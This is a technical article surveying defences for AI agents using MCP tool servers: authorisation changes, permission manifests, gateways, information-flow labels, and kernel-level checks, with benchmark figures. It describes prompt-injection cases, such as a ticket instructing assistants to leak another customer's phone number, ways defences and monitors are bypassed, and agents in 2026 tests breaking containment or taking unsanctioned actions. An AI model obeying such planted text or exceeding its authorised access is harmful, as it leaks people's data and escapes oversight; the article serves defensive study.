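The first MCP specification had no authorisation framework. The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 changelog added one based on OAuth.

In June 2025, the project introduced a separate authorisation server to log users in and issue tokens, so tool servers no longer had to do either (Parecki, 2025). Clients also had to name the tool server they wanted a token for (Model Context Protocol changelog, June 2025). Without that name, a dishonest help-desk vendor might take the token it receives from the support agent and use it at the billing company's server. The billing server can now see that the token was meant for another service and refuse it.

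The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog lets clients request further permissions as they need them and introduces a published document that a client can use to identify itself. The July 2026 changelog makes that document the preferred method of identification and deprecates an older method, in which clients register themselves automatically.

The July version also addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses two authorisation servers and gives one of them a login code that the other issued. According to the Model Context Protocol's 2026 release post, these attacks are more common in MCP because one client often deals with many servers. The client must now record the authorisation server's name at the start and compare it with any name in the reply. If the reply has no name, the client may still accept it, unless that server has announced that it always includes one. Clients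 must also keep separate credentials for each authorisation server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that none of these ideas is new to OAuth.

Another rule fits less well with least privilege. When a server refuses a call because the token lacks a permission, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises the client to request the missing permission along with all those it requested before. This keeps the client from losing access halfway through a job, but an agent that works for weeks could accumulate every permission that any of its tasks needed. A company can prevent this by starting each task with a new token with limited permissions.

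The newest version also removes sessions, which servers had used to recognise a returning client. A server that needs to keep data between calls can instead issue a handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Attackers no longer have session identifiers to steal, but the handle now sits in the prompt alongside untrusted text. The server should therefore check that the caller owns the handle, not just that it exists.

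### What the protocol leaves to the company

Authorisation remains optional in MCP. The specification also advises against using its OAuth process for local servers that communicate over standard input and output. Those servers take their credentials from the environment, so they have the same problems with stored keys as any other program.

TechInformed reports that, according to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. The Model Context Protocol project's authorisation group leaves end-user login to the host, and questions about a server's identity and origin to other groups in the project. A valid token lets the support agent use the vendor's server, but it is no evidence that the vendor is honest or that its search tool works as described.

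The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes gaps to close before using MCP in security-critical environments. According to TechInformed, these include weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logs. The July version of MCP tightens the handling of credentials, but companies still have to design their own approvals and decide what each tool may do.

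New features also create more work for defenders. Servers can now supply interactive pages, and SecurityWeek reports a warning that these may carry hostile scripts, as ordinary web pages can. Support for long-running tasks also lets an attacker start a resource-intensive job with one request, then disconnect while the server keeps running it.

### Permissions for a tool server

Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound applies the permission model of Android phones to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest that lists the files, network access and secrets it needs. An enforcement program runs the server and blocks any access the manifest doesn't allow, without requiring changes to the server's code.

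The opening example is a maps server with a harmless description. When an agent asks for details of a place, the server's code replaces the address of the real map service with an attacker's. Reading the description would not reveal this, but a manifest that allows connections only to the real map service would block this one.

The researchers collected 296 popular servers and showed that software could generate manifests from source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied confirmed that 80.9% were correct as written and that the permission categories covered everything their servers needed. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

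The low overhead makes AgentBound practical, but people still have to review the manifests. Nearly one in five needed correction, even among those whose developers were interested enough to reply. Because a manifest generated from source code describes what the code does, a malicious server's manifest could include contacting the attacker, and a reviewer who approved it unread would permit the attack.

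AgentBound can't confine a server that runs on a vendor's machines. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't stop a server from misusing the access it is allowed. For example, if the support company runs the search server itself and allows it to contact the vendor, the server can still send the vendor a customer's phone number.

### How a gateway presents the tools

Companies with many tool servers often connect their agents through a gateway. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways. Four give the model the full list of tools, and three let it search for them, so it reads a description only when it finds or requests one.

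The main tests used 450 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary, a third had a malicious instruction in the user's prompt, and a third were indirect attacks, with the instruction in a tool or in data the agent encountered. The table gives averages for each type of gateway before the researchers added any irrelevant tools.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed, full list | Ordinary tasks completed, search | Indirect attacks that succeeded, full list | Indirect attacks that succeeded, search |
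|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 75.3% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 87.2% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | 86.7% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

The low attack success rates for GPT-5.1 are partly misleading, because an agent that can't find the right tool may fail at the attacker's task too. With one search gateway, GPT-5.1 under OpenAI's kit completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4 gives a fairer comparison because it completed about the same share of ordinary tasks with both types of gateway. About a third fewer indirect attacks succeeded against it with search.

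Almost all of that gain came from attacks in tools. When the hostile text was in ordinary data, the two types performed about equally, and the same was true of GPT-5.4 when the instruction was in the user's prompt. The search gateways probably helped because the model read fewer malicious descriptions, not because the gateways recognised them. A company can get some of the same benefit by removing tools its agent doesn't need.

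GPT-5.4 was also harder to attack than GPT-5.1 when both had the full list. This is weak evidence against Acharya and Gupta's explanation that these attacks work because more capable models follow instructions better. Each main test ran only once and the models are no longer current, so small differences between individual gateways mean little.

The researchers then added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. With GPT-5.4, the full list used an average of 233,300 tokens (fragments of words) per turn, compared with 12,600 for search. With the added tools, search also did slightly better on ordinary tasks, at 85.6% against 83.3%. A large company therefore has reason to prefer search on cost alone, though a script can still bypass either type of gateway.

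### Checks on the connection and on the action

An encrypted connection to an approved server can still carry a request that nobody authorised. Liu's benchmark compares controls on the connection with eight rules that apply when an action runs. For example, the action needs a matching grant, a tool's description never grants authority, the software must identify the actual resource, and each approval works only once.

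| Controls | Violations that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic connection | 18 | 25 |
| Ownership checks, warnings about suspicious text, and approval prompts that the user always accepts | 11 | 24 |
| The same, but the user always declines | 3 | 14 |
| All eight rules | 0 | 25 |

Declining every prompt stopped most violations but blocked 11 legitimate workflows. Liu also removed individual checks from one of the two versions. Without the check for a matching grant, six more attacks succeeded, and without the check on who owns a handle, two more did.

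The rules can also block legitimate calls when no attack occurs. In the tests with live models, hostile text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. Across both models, the checks refused 40 calls that did not advance an attacker's goal, usually because a date, title or channel name differed from the reference solution. In 13 sessions, the agent completed the task without the checks but failed with them. A company that writes very exact grants should expect some such failures, even with a model that is hard to trick.

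The checks can also miss a leak when every call is authorised. An agent may read a private note with valid permission and then paste its text into a message to another permitted destination. Liu tested a stricter design that gives the agent only a handle for the note and has the software check the destination before moving the contents. This stopped the tested leak but also prevented the agent from showing the note to a user who was entitled to read it.

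### Permissions granted by clicking

An agent that controls a screen may have only a few general tools, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses where to click, and the harness clicks there and takes another screenshot. The list of tools includes "click" but doesn't show that a click might issue a refund, delete something or grant a permission. Clicks are hard to match to the equivalent commands, so a rule about refunds on the billing server may not apply to refunds made through the old refund page.

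Clicking can also give other software new access. Suppose the support agent uses a website to share one file of March refunds with an accountant's reporting app. The site offers access to that file or to the whole drive, and selects the whole drive by default. If the agent clicks "Continue" without changing the selection, the accountant gets the file and the task looks successful, but the app may keep access to the rest of the drive.

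In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake in a web application they built, with no attacker involved. The tasks included choosing permissions for photos, files and location. The agent could grant the minimum access, grant more than the task needed, or refuse access the task required. The researchers kept the tasks and options the same but changed which option stood out and which was preselected.

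The results below are for tasks with one permission choice, when the broad option both stood out and was already selected.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Correct minimum permission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 40% |

A company that measured only completed tasks would have rated all three agents nearly perfect. The two Qwen agents also chose wrongly in 18% and 28% of cases on a neutral page, so the page design was not the only cause of their errors.

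Safer defaults helped but sometimes made the task harder. When the page preselected the minimum permission, Qwen2.5 chose correctly in 96% of cases but completed only 64% of the tasks. Qwen3.5 did not have this problem. Telling the agents to choose the minimum permission raised Qwen2.5's score from 26% to 68% on the most misleading pages, but raised Qwen3.5's only from 12% to 20% on pages that simply preselected the broad option.

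Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate checker. The agent lists the available options and proposes one. The checker reads the user's request and this list but never sees the screen, so the page's design can't influence it directly. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and if they still disagree, the checker decides. On the most misleading pages, this raised the share of correct choices to 96% to 100%, while the agents still completed 98% to 100% of tasks. The checker used the same model as the agent, so a company may not need a stronger one.

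The checker still depends on the agent to copy the options accurately. The researchers' application also had a known correct permission for every task, whereas real consent pages can be vague about what they grant.

Screen control could also weaken MCP's consent step. To connect a remote server, the client usually opens a browser page where the user approves access. If the agent controls a browser where a support manager is already logged in, it could click the approval itself. A separate browser profile, with only the logins the task requires, would prevent the agent from using the manager's consent pages.

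## How do permitted steps on separate channels combine into harm?

Even with the manager's login removed from its browser, an agent can do harm using only the access its company meant to give it. Suppose the support agent may read tickets, look up customers and reply to whoever wrote the ticket. Customer 104 asks which plan it is on, and adds a sentence telling AI assistants to include the phone number of Birch Café, customer 102. The agent reads the ticket, looks up both customers and replies. The company allows each step, but together they give customer 104 another customer's phone number.

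The narrow database role described earlier would have prevented this, but an agent that searches for similar complaints needs data about several customers at once.

### Why a check on each step misses the leak

Every check works correctly here. The ticket system confirms that the agent may read tickets, and the database confirms that the agent's account may read customer records. A check on the reply finds an approved recipient and a phone number, which is normal because support replies often confirm the customer's own number. The reply is a leak only because the number came from customer 102's record and is going to customer 104. The database records where the number came from and the messaging service records where it is going, but neither system records both.

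Liu found this limit when testing real tool servers. Permissions for individual calls stopped the agent from writing where it wasn't allowed to, but not from sending sensitive text as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. A budget covering the whole session stopped these leaks, but it also refused unrelated work.

### Two rules of thumb

The simplest defense is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves never to combine the three. This is hard because a single tool may supply all of them. Willison's example is a GitHub tool server that could read public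 posts, open private projects and publish changes.

Willison also distrusts products that promise to detect such attacks, because a determined attacker can still get past one that catches 95% of them. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) supports this with a later study, in which researchers attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks as they went. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

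Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Under the rule, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

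The support agent has all three, so the company would have to give something up.

| What the company removes | How the support agent would work | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It handles only requests written by staff | Automatic handling of customers' tickets |
| Sensitive systems and private data | It answers general questions | Account look-ups and refunds |
| Unsupervised changes and messages | It drafts replies and refunds for a person to approve | Much of the time saved |

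Only the last option lets the agent still do most of its job. Meta also allows some agents to switch between combinations during a session. For example, an agent could research a problem on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison likes the Rule of Two because it also covers other harms, such as an agent obeying a hostile instruction to delete the customer table. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems can change only unimportant things, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is reasonable, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive,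 and they may not consider a staging server sensitive until an agent finds a production key on it.

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a bad action without reading it. Both rules are also based on what an agent could do with data in general, so they do not distinguish a reply that tells customer 104 about their own plan from one that reveals customer 102's phone number.

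### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control can separate those two replies. The software labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, carries the label over to anything the agent produces from that data, and checks the label before an action takes effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether it came from a trusted source.

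When the agent combines data, the software labels the result with the intersection of the inputs' lists of readers, so only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. Anything in a model's prompt can affect its output, so the safe assumption is that the output depends on all of it. The labels for customer 104's ticket would change as follows.

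| What the agent has just read | Who may read that item | Who may read anything based on the whole prompt | Is the whole prompt trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | Anyone | Anyone | Yes |
| Customer 104's ticket | Customer 104 and staff | Customer 104 and staff | No |
| Customer 104's plan | Customer 104 and staff | Customer 104 and staff | No |
| Customer 102's phone number | Customer 102 and staff | Staff | No |

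Before sending a reply, the software checks that every recipient is on the current list of readers. If the agent replies after looking up customer 104's plan, the check passes. Once the agent has also read customer 102's phone number, the software refuses to send customer 104 anything based on that prompt. The check doesn't depend on detecting the hostile sentence, so rewording it doesn't help an attacker.

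Costa and colleagues describe another rule, for integrity, that lets the agent take a consequential action only if its decision is based on trusted data. This would stop a hostile ticket from causing a refund, but it would also stop an honest one, because the prompt becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads any ticket.

### Keeping the ticket away from the planner

One way around this problem, proposed by Willison, is to split the work between two models. A planning model chooses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

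CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the planning model makes a plan from the trusted request, and an interpreter carries it out. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policy before every tool call. The policy check is meant to catch cases where a hostile ticket changes a value that the plan uses, such as a recipient's address.

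FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the prompt less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The support agent's planner could then ask the quarantined model whether the ticket reports a duplicate charge and allow only "yes" or "no". An answer that short can't contain an instruction, so the company might let it influence a refund. A customer can still lie about being charged twice, so the refund tool has to check the invoices.

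FIDES restricts where data goes, but the agent's behaviour can still reveal confidential information. If the agent offers a discount only to customers whose accounts are marked as likely to leave, a customer who gets the offer learns something about the mark without seeing it. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a stricter rule would block most outside actions once the agent had read anything confidential.

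### What CaMeL and FIDES cost in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, whose 97 harmless tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, after the researchers discounted three that AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successes.

This perfect score comes partly from how they assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing what attacks will come. A company that forgot to label the "company name" field in its customer table would get no warning from the software.

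Enforcing the rules on an ordinary agent cut its completion rate in banking from 98.8% to 37.5%, because many of the tasks involved acting on a file the agent had just read. FIDES did better, completing 52.5% of tasks in banking and 47.6% in Slack, compared with 20% in Slack for the ordinary agent with checks. In travel, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks (41% against 73%), mostly because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Using OpenAI's o1 raised the travel figure to 68%, so newer models would probably lose even fewer tasks.

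*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. In later tests, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The developers of a rival system ran that test and had to adapt CaMeL's code to do so, but other researchers got similar results. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 18 of 48 harmless runs, about half its rate with the policies off.

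Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, it can miss information that an agent reveals by skipping a step. They built their own agent on a small programming language and used a computer to check a proof that its labels cover every value. The agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Part of the gain comes from a command that lets the agent's plan mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable. A reviewer can see each exception, but the command also creates a way for attacks to succeed.

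Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it lists. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a false one when the user has told the agent to follow the file. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL failed on the same case in its original tests. The support company would face this problem if it told its agent to grant whatever refund is requested in a ticket.

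### Extending labels to the shell

CaMeL and FIDES check calls to tools with known effects, such as sending an email. A shell command can read and change almost anything, so the software can't label its results in advance. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that works out the labels while the command runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which network services it contacts. It combines the labels of those files and services with the label of the agent's prompt. Before the command sends anything over the network, Flowsh checks whether the destination may receive data with the combined label. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows it and otherwise asks the user. Files keep their labels afterwards, even through a restart. Kim and colleagues find no mention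 of such persistence in the published description of ActPlane's tracking across events.

Suppose the support agent's script reads customer 102's invoice and writes a summary. A week later, the agent opens that summary while answering customer 104. The summary still has customer 102's restrictions, so the agent can't send it to customer 104 without approval.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, 19 attacks based on those tasks, and the 89 shell tasks in Terminal-Bench. To make the attacks as severe as possible, they gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read the hostile text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve anything.

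| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Sandbox similar to Claude Code's | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Very strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels on the agent only, not inside the shell | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

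Flowsh completed far more tasks than any other control that stopped every attack. The sandbox similar to Claude Code's completed more of both kinds of task than Flowsh and let through only three attacks, all from the same test case. A company that handles sensitive records might still prefer Flowsh, because an attacker who finds one such gap can use it again.

On office tasks, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that required data both untrusted and confidential. Nearly all of the support agent's work requires such data, so running the agent without any approvals would probably be impractical.

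With approvals, Flowsh completed 21 of those 27 runs and 88.2% of office tasks overall, compared with 96.1% for the sandbox that allows everything. Flowsh asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task, while that sandbox needed 6.7 because the test required approval for anything a control couldn't guarantee was safe. The approver was software that always decided correctly. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people decide better when they get fewer, more detailed requests.

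Flowsh also makes agents slower. A single shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second, up from less than 0.1 seconds, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. The same approach is possible for agents that use a browser. *SPIDES* (2026) reports that tasks with such controls cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 each, about twice as much as without them.

### When labels pile up

Labels become stricter as an agent reads more, and they don't loosen automatically. Suppose the support agent handles customer 102's ticket and then customer 104's in the same conversation. Only staff may read both customers' data, so the agent can no longer reply to either customer, even though neither customer did anything wrong. Starting a new conversation for each ticket solves this case.

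Researchers call the general problem label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how far better design can reduce it. They generated thousands of artificial tasks, spread the steps of each among several agents, and counted the steps that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some. The count was lower when agents could communicate directly, because data did not have to pass through other agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also lowered it, as did using more agents, though that added many more connections to monitor.

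No arrangement removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. For example, the support company might let its software publish the average number of complaints per month, even though the complaints are confidential. The simulation involved no language model and no real work, so it is better evidence of how labels spread than of how many tasks a company would lose.

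When work is split among agents, data can also lose its label as it passes from one agent to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), attacks on groups of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran its own copy. The remaining successful attacks all relied on this loss of labels, and tracking labels across the whole group stopped them.

### Harm without an attacker

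An agent can combine permitted steps harmfully even if nobody has planted an instruction. Suppose customer 104 sends an ordinary ticket about a double charge. The agent searches for similar cases, finds that customer 102 had the same problem, and pastes that ticket into its reply as an example, with the phone number still in it. The agent has taken the same steps as in the attack and caused the same leak.

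The check on readers would stop this reply, because it depends only on where the data came from and where it is going. The integrity rule would not help with a mistake that involves only trusted data. Many systems also waive the check on readers when an agent has read only trusted data. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, such an agent could send confidential data anywhere, on the assumption that no outsider had influenced the decision. If a support manager asked for a report and the agent sent it to the wrong accountant, that policy would allow it. Removing the exception would catch the mistake, but the agent would need more approvals and would finish fewer tasks on its own.

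In two incidents in 2026, agents went well beyond their tasks during security tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, agents in a UK AI Security Institute test took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs, without escaping their sandbox.

These agents were working on hacking exercises, so we can't infer much from the incidents about how often a support agent would misbehave. But Bhushan usefully distinguishes between them. OpenAI's agents broke through their containment, which stronger isolation might have prevented. The institute's sandbox worked as designed, but its agents used abilities they already had, which went beyond what anyone had meant to authorise.

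Labels would probably not have stopped the institute's agents either, at least under a policy like the one in the Flowsh tests, which lets an agent send public information anywhere. An agent can do harm with only public information, for example by pestering a stranger. The support company therefore has to limit the agent's actions as well as its data, for instance with a reply tool that can write only to the author of the current ticket.

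## Where can an action be checked, and what can each position see?

A reply tool that can write only to the current ticket's author has its limit built in. For most other rules, a company needs an enforcement point, a place where software can check an action and stop it before it takes effect. Suppose the support company wants a person to approve any refund over $50. It could put that check in a gateway in front of its tool servers, in the harness, in a library that the agent's software loads, or in the kernel of the machine that runs the agent. Different information about the refund is available at each position.

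| Position | When the agent uses a refund tool on a tool server | When a script uses the billing key |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The tool's name, the customer and the amount | Nothing |
| Harness | The same, plus the ticket and the conversation | The command that starts the script |
| Library in the agent's process | The values passed to the tool | At most, the command that starts the script |
| Kernel | A connection to the tool server | The files the script opens and its connection to the billing company |

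The $50 rule depends on the refund amount, which a kernel-level control normally can't read. A gateway can read it, but only if the refund passes through the gateway.

### Checking calls at the gateway

Microsoft argues that MCP needs a checking layer between agents and tool servers because the protocol lets agents find and call tools but has no mechanism for deciding whether a particular call should run. In Microsoft's tests, more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded when instructions to the model were the only protection.

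*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) makes a broader case for checking actions at the protocol level. Every framework that supports MCP sends the same kind of request to call a tool, so one checkpoint can cover them all, and a company keeps its checks when it changes framework. Son built the checkpoint into the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox and must go through the kernel to use a tool, so the checkpoint can inspect each request as a gateway would, while the kernel protects it from tampering.

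The gateway runs six checks on each call. It checks the call's format, the agent's trust level and how often the agent has called the tool, looks for known attack phrases, asks a language model whether the action is dangerous, and applies 12 fixed rules. To get the model's judgement, the gateway compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. If the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

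Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls and tested the gateway on them. The gateway caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only 10 dangerous calls. The fixed checks had access to every argument but mostly couldn't determine what the call would do. Enforcing a numerical rule such as the $50 limit doesn't require that judgement, so a company could use the model only for calls that are harder to classify.

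The model is also the slowest part. It took about 358 milliseconds per check on ordinary server software, which limits the gateway to fewer than three calls a second. In a separate test on Anima OS itself, it took about 2.6 seconds. The other checks and the log together took about 0.011 milliseconds.

Son also counted 59 routes from an agent to the rest of the system. The gateway covered 43 of them. Another ten only read information about the system or touched nothing that needed protection, but the remaining six reached real resources without any check. Son had claimed complete coverage in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew the claim after this count. Son designed an entire operating system around one checkpoint and still missed six routes, so a company adding a gateway to ordinary computers should expect to miss some too.

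### Checking in the harness or in a library

The harness has the most context. It holds the ticket, the conversation and the login used to open the ticket, so it can check whether the customer named in a refund request is the customer who wrote in. A gateway can make that check only if the harness also sends it the identity of the customer who wrote in.

A company that didn't write its own harness can add checks through a library. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source set of such libraries in April. The toolkit's policy engine checks actions before they run, and the toolkit works alongside existing agent frameworks, so a company can adopt it without rebuilding its agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that the project ships with more than 9,500 tests, which is a good sign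 of careful engineering. However, software tests mostly confirm that code does what its developers intended.

The toolkit's policy engine normally runs in the same process as the agent's software, with the same access to memory. In one post, Microsoft compares the toolkit to a kernel for AI agents, which is misleading if taken literally. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the toolkit's own description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

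Son considers this a basic weakness of any safety library. Code running in the same process can skip the library's check or change its result without exploiting a bug, and no improvement to the library can prevent that. Son is right that such code has the same privileges as the library, but the danger depends on whether an attacker can run code in that process. A model that only requests tools produces text, which can't alter a library unless something executes it. The Semantic Kernel search flaw allowed text to be executed this way, and some tools run the model's code inside the harness process. For an agent with tools like these, the check should run in another process under a different account.

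### Checking in the kernel

A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A kernel-level control can therefore observe a script's actions no matter how the agent started it.

ActPlane, the system by Zheng and colleagues, is the strongest example in favor of this position. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. To enforce the rule about testing before a commit, ActPlane records when the agent edits a source file and when the test program finishes successfully. When the commit program starts, ActPlane checks whether a successful test came after the latest edit. If none did, it ends the commit program and tells the agent to run the tests. It catches a commit inside a script in the same way.

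ActPlane can also label processes, files and network connections, and it passes the labels on as data moves between them. The support company could use this to stop any program that has read a customer's invoice from contacting an unknown host. The agent can add stricter rules for itself but can't weaken the ones loaded before it started, which stay in force until it finishes.

How many of the rules that people give agents could a kernel enforce? Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of 2,116 statements, 1,361 were instructions to do or avoid something, and the rest described the project.

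| What a check on the instruction would need | Share of the 1,361 instructions |
|---|---|
| One system event, such as deleting a file | 29% |
| The order of several events, or data moving between them | 16% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| The agent's reasoning, wording or style | 17% |

ActPlane aims to enforce the first two groups, which make up 45% of the instructions. These instructions usually omit details, such as which command runs the tests, so Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent read each project and write the rules. The agent produced valid rules for all 607 instructions in these groups, at about three cents each. A support company's instructions would probably be less suited to enforcement in the kernel, since many would concern amounts, customers and the wording of replies.

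### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 of these instructions, using five recorded pieces of work for each: two that followed the instruction and three that broke it. They replayed each recording, let the agent continue, and used a language model to judge whether ActPlane had handled it correctly.

| Control | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs left alone, of 76 |
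|---|---|---|
| A language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

Overall, ActPlane was right in 75.8% of runs, compared with 45.3% to 53.7% for the other controls. Most of its lead came from violations inside scripts or other files, which made up two thirds of the violations in the test. The controls performed about equally well on direct violations, so the result reflects how much of the agent's activity ActPlane can observe more than how well it judges an action.

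ActPlane's explanations mattered as much as its position. It detected about three quarters of violations with or without them, but agents complied in 97.7% of detected cases when it explained the problem and in only 31.4% when it refused without explanation. An ordinary sandbox doesn't explain its refusals, so an agent may keep trying something forbidden because it doesn't know why it failed.

The full version also interfered with 18 compliant runs, nearly always because a rule was too broad. Writing good rules is still a problem, although one round of corrections fixed 26 of the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct.

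A separate test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead to unsafe actions, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, using rules that another AI agent had written from the task descriptions alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

The 28 failures show the limits of checking actions in the kernel. Some involved harmful chat messages or harmful text in a file, and ActPlane inspects neither. In others, the harm happened inside a separate service, such as a database. A kernel check would miss a mistaken refund for the same reason, because the change happens on the billing company's computers and the local kernel records only a connection.

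ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9%. The slowdown was larger for work with constant file and process activity, reaching 8.4% when the researchers compiled the Linux kernel with 100 rules loaded. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so few users would notice the slowdown.

### Telling the kernel what the user asked for

A kernel-level control could assess actions better if it had information about the user's task. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a system built to try to provide this information. Argus collects the user's request from channels that hostile web pages and files can't write to, such as the terminal, and determines from it which files and network destinations the agent may use.

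Argus pauses certain operations in the kernel before they take effect, including network transmissions and changes to files outside the working folder. It checks each one against the permitted files and destinations, and passes unclear cases to a language model. If an operation is not allowed, Argus ends only the process responsible, and the agent can try another way to finish its task.

Kashyap and colleagues tested four models against attacks hidden mostly in web pages, files and search results. On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus, 28.6 percentage points more than without it. The models resisted some of these attacks on their own. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, resisted about 92% without Argus.

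Argus did best when an attack required unusual activity, such as sending a stored key to an unfamiliar host, and much worse when the harmful operations looked like normal work. In the tests with hostile files, search results and web pages, only 20% to 46.7% of attacks failed against three of the models. Knowing the requested task evidently isn't enough to tell whether one more web request is part of it. Argus also raised alerts on up to 27.9% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

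With GPT-5.1, Argus resisted 61.1% of the attacks, while CaMeL, which checks actions before they reach the operating system, resisted 54.8%, a difference of about eight scenarios out of 126. The gap in useful work was larger, with agents completing 98.2% of tasks under Argus and 77.0% under CaMeL. The attacks all involved an agent with a shell, which suits a kernel-level defence such as Argus better than tool calls do, and CaMeL's developers had tested it on tool calls.

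### Putting a separate layer around every interface

Zou and colleagues argue that neither kind of check is enough alone. A check on a tool's arguments can miss what the tool does afterwards, and a check on system calls can't distinguish a legitimate file change from one based on a false note in the agent's memory.

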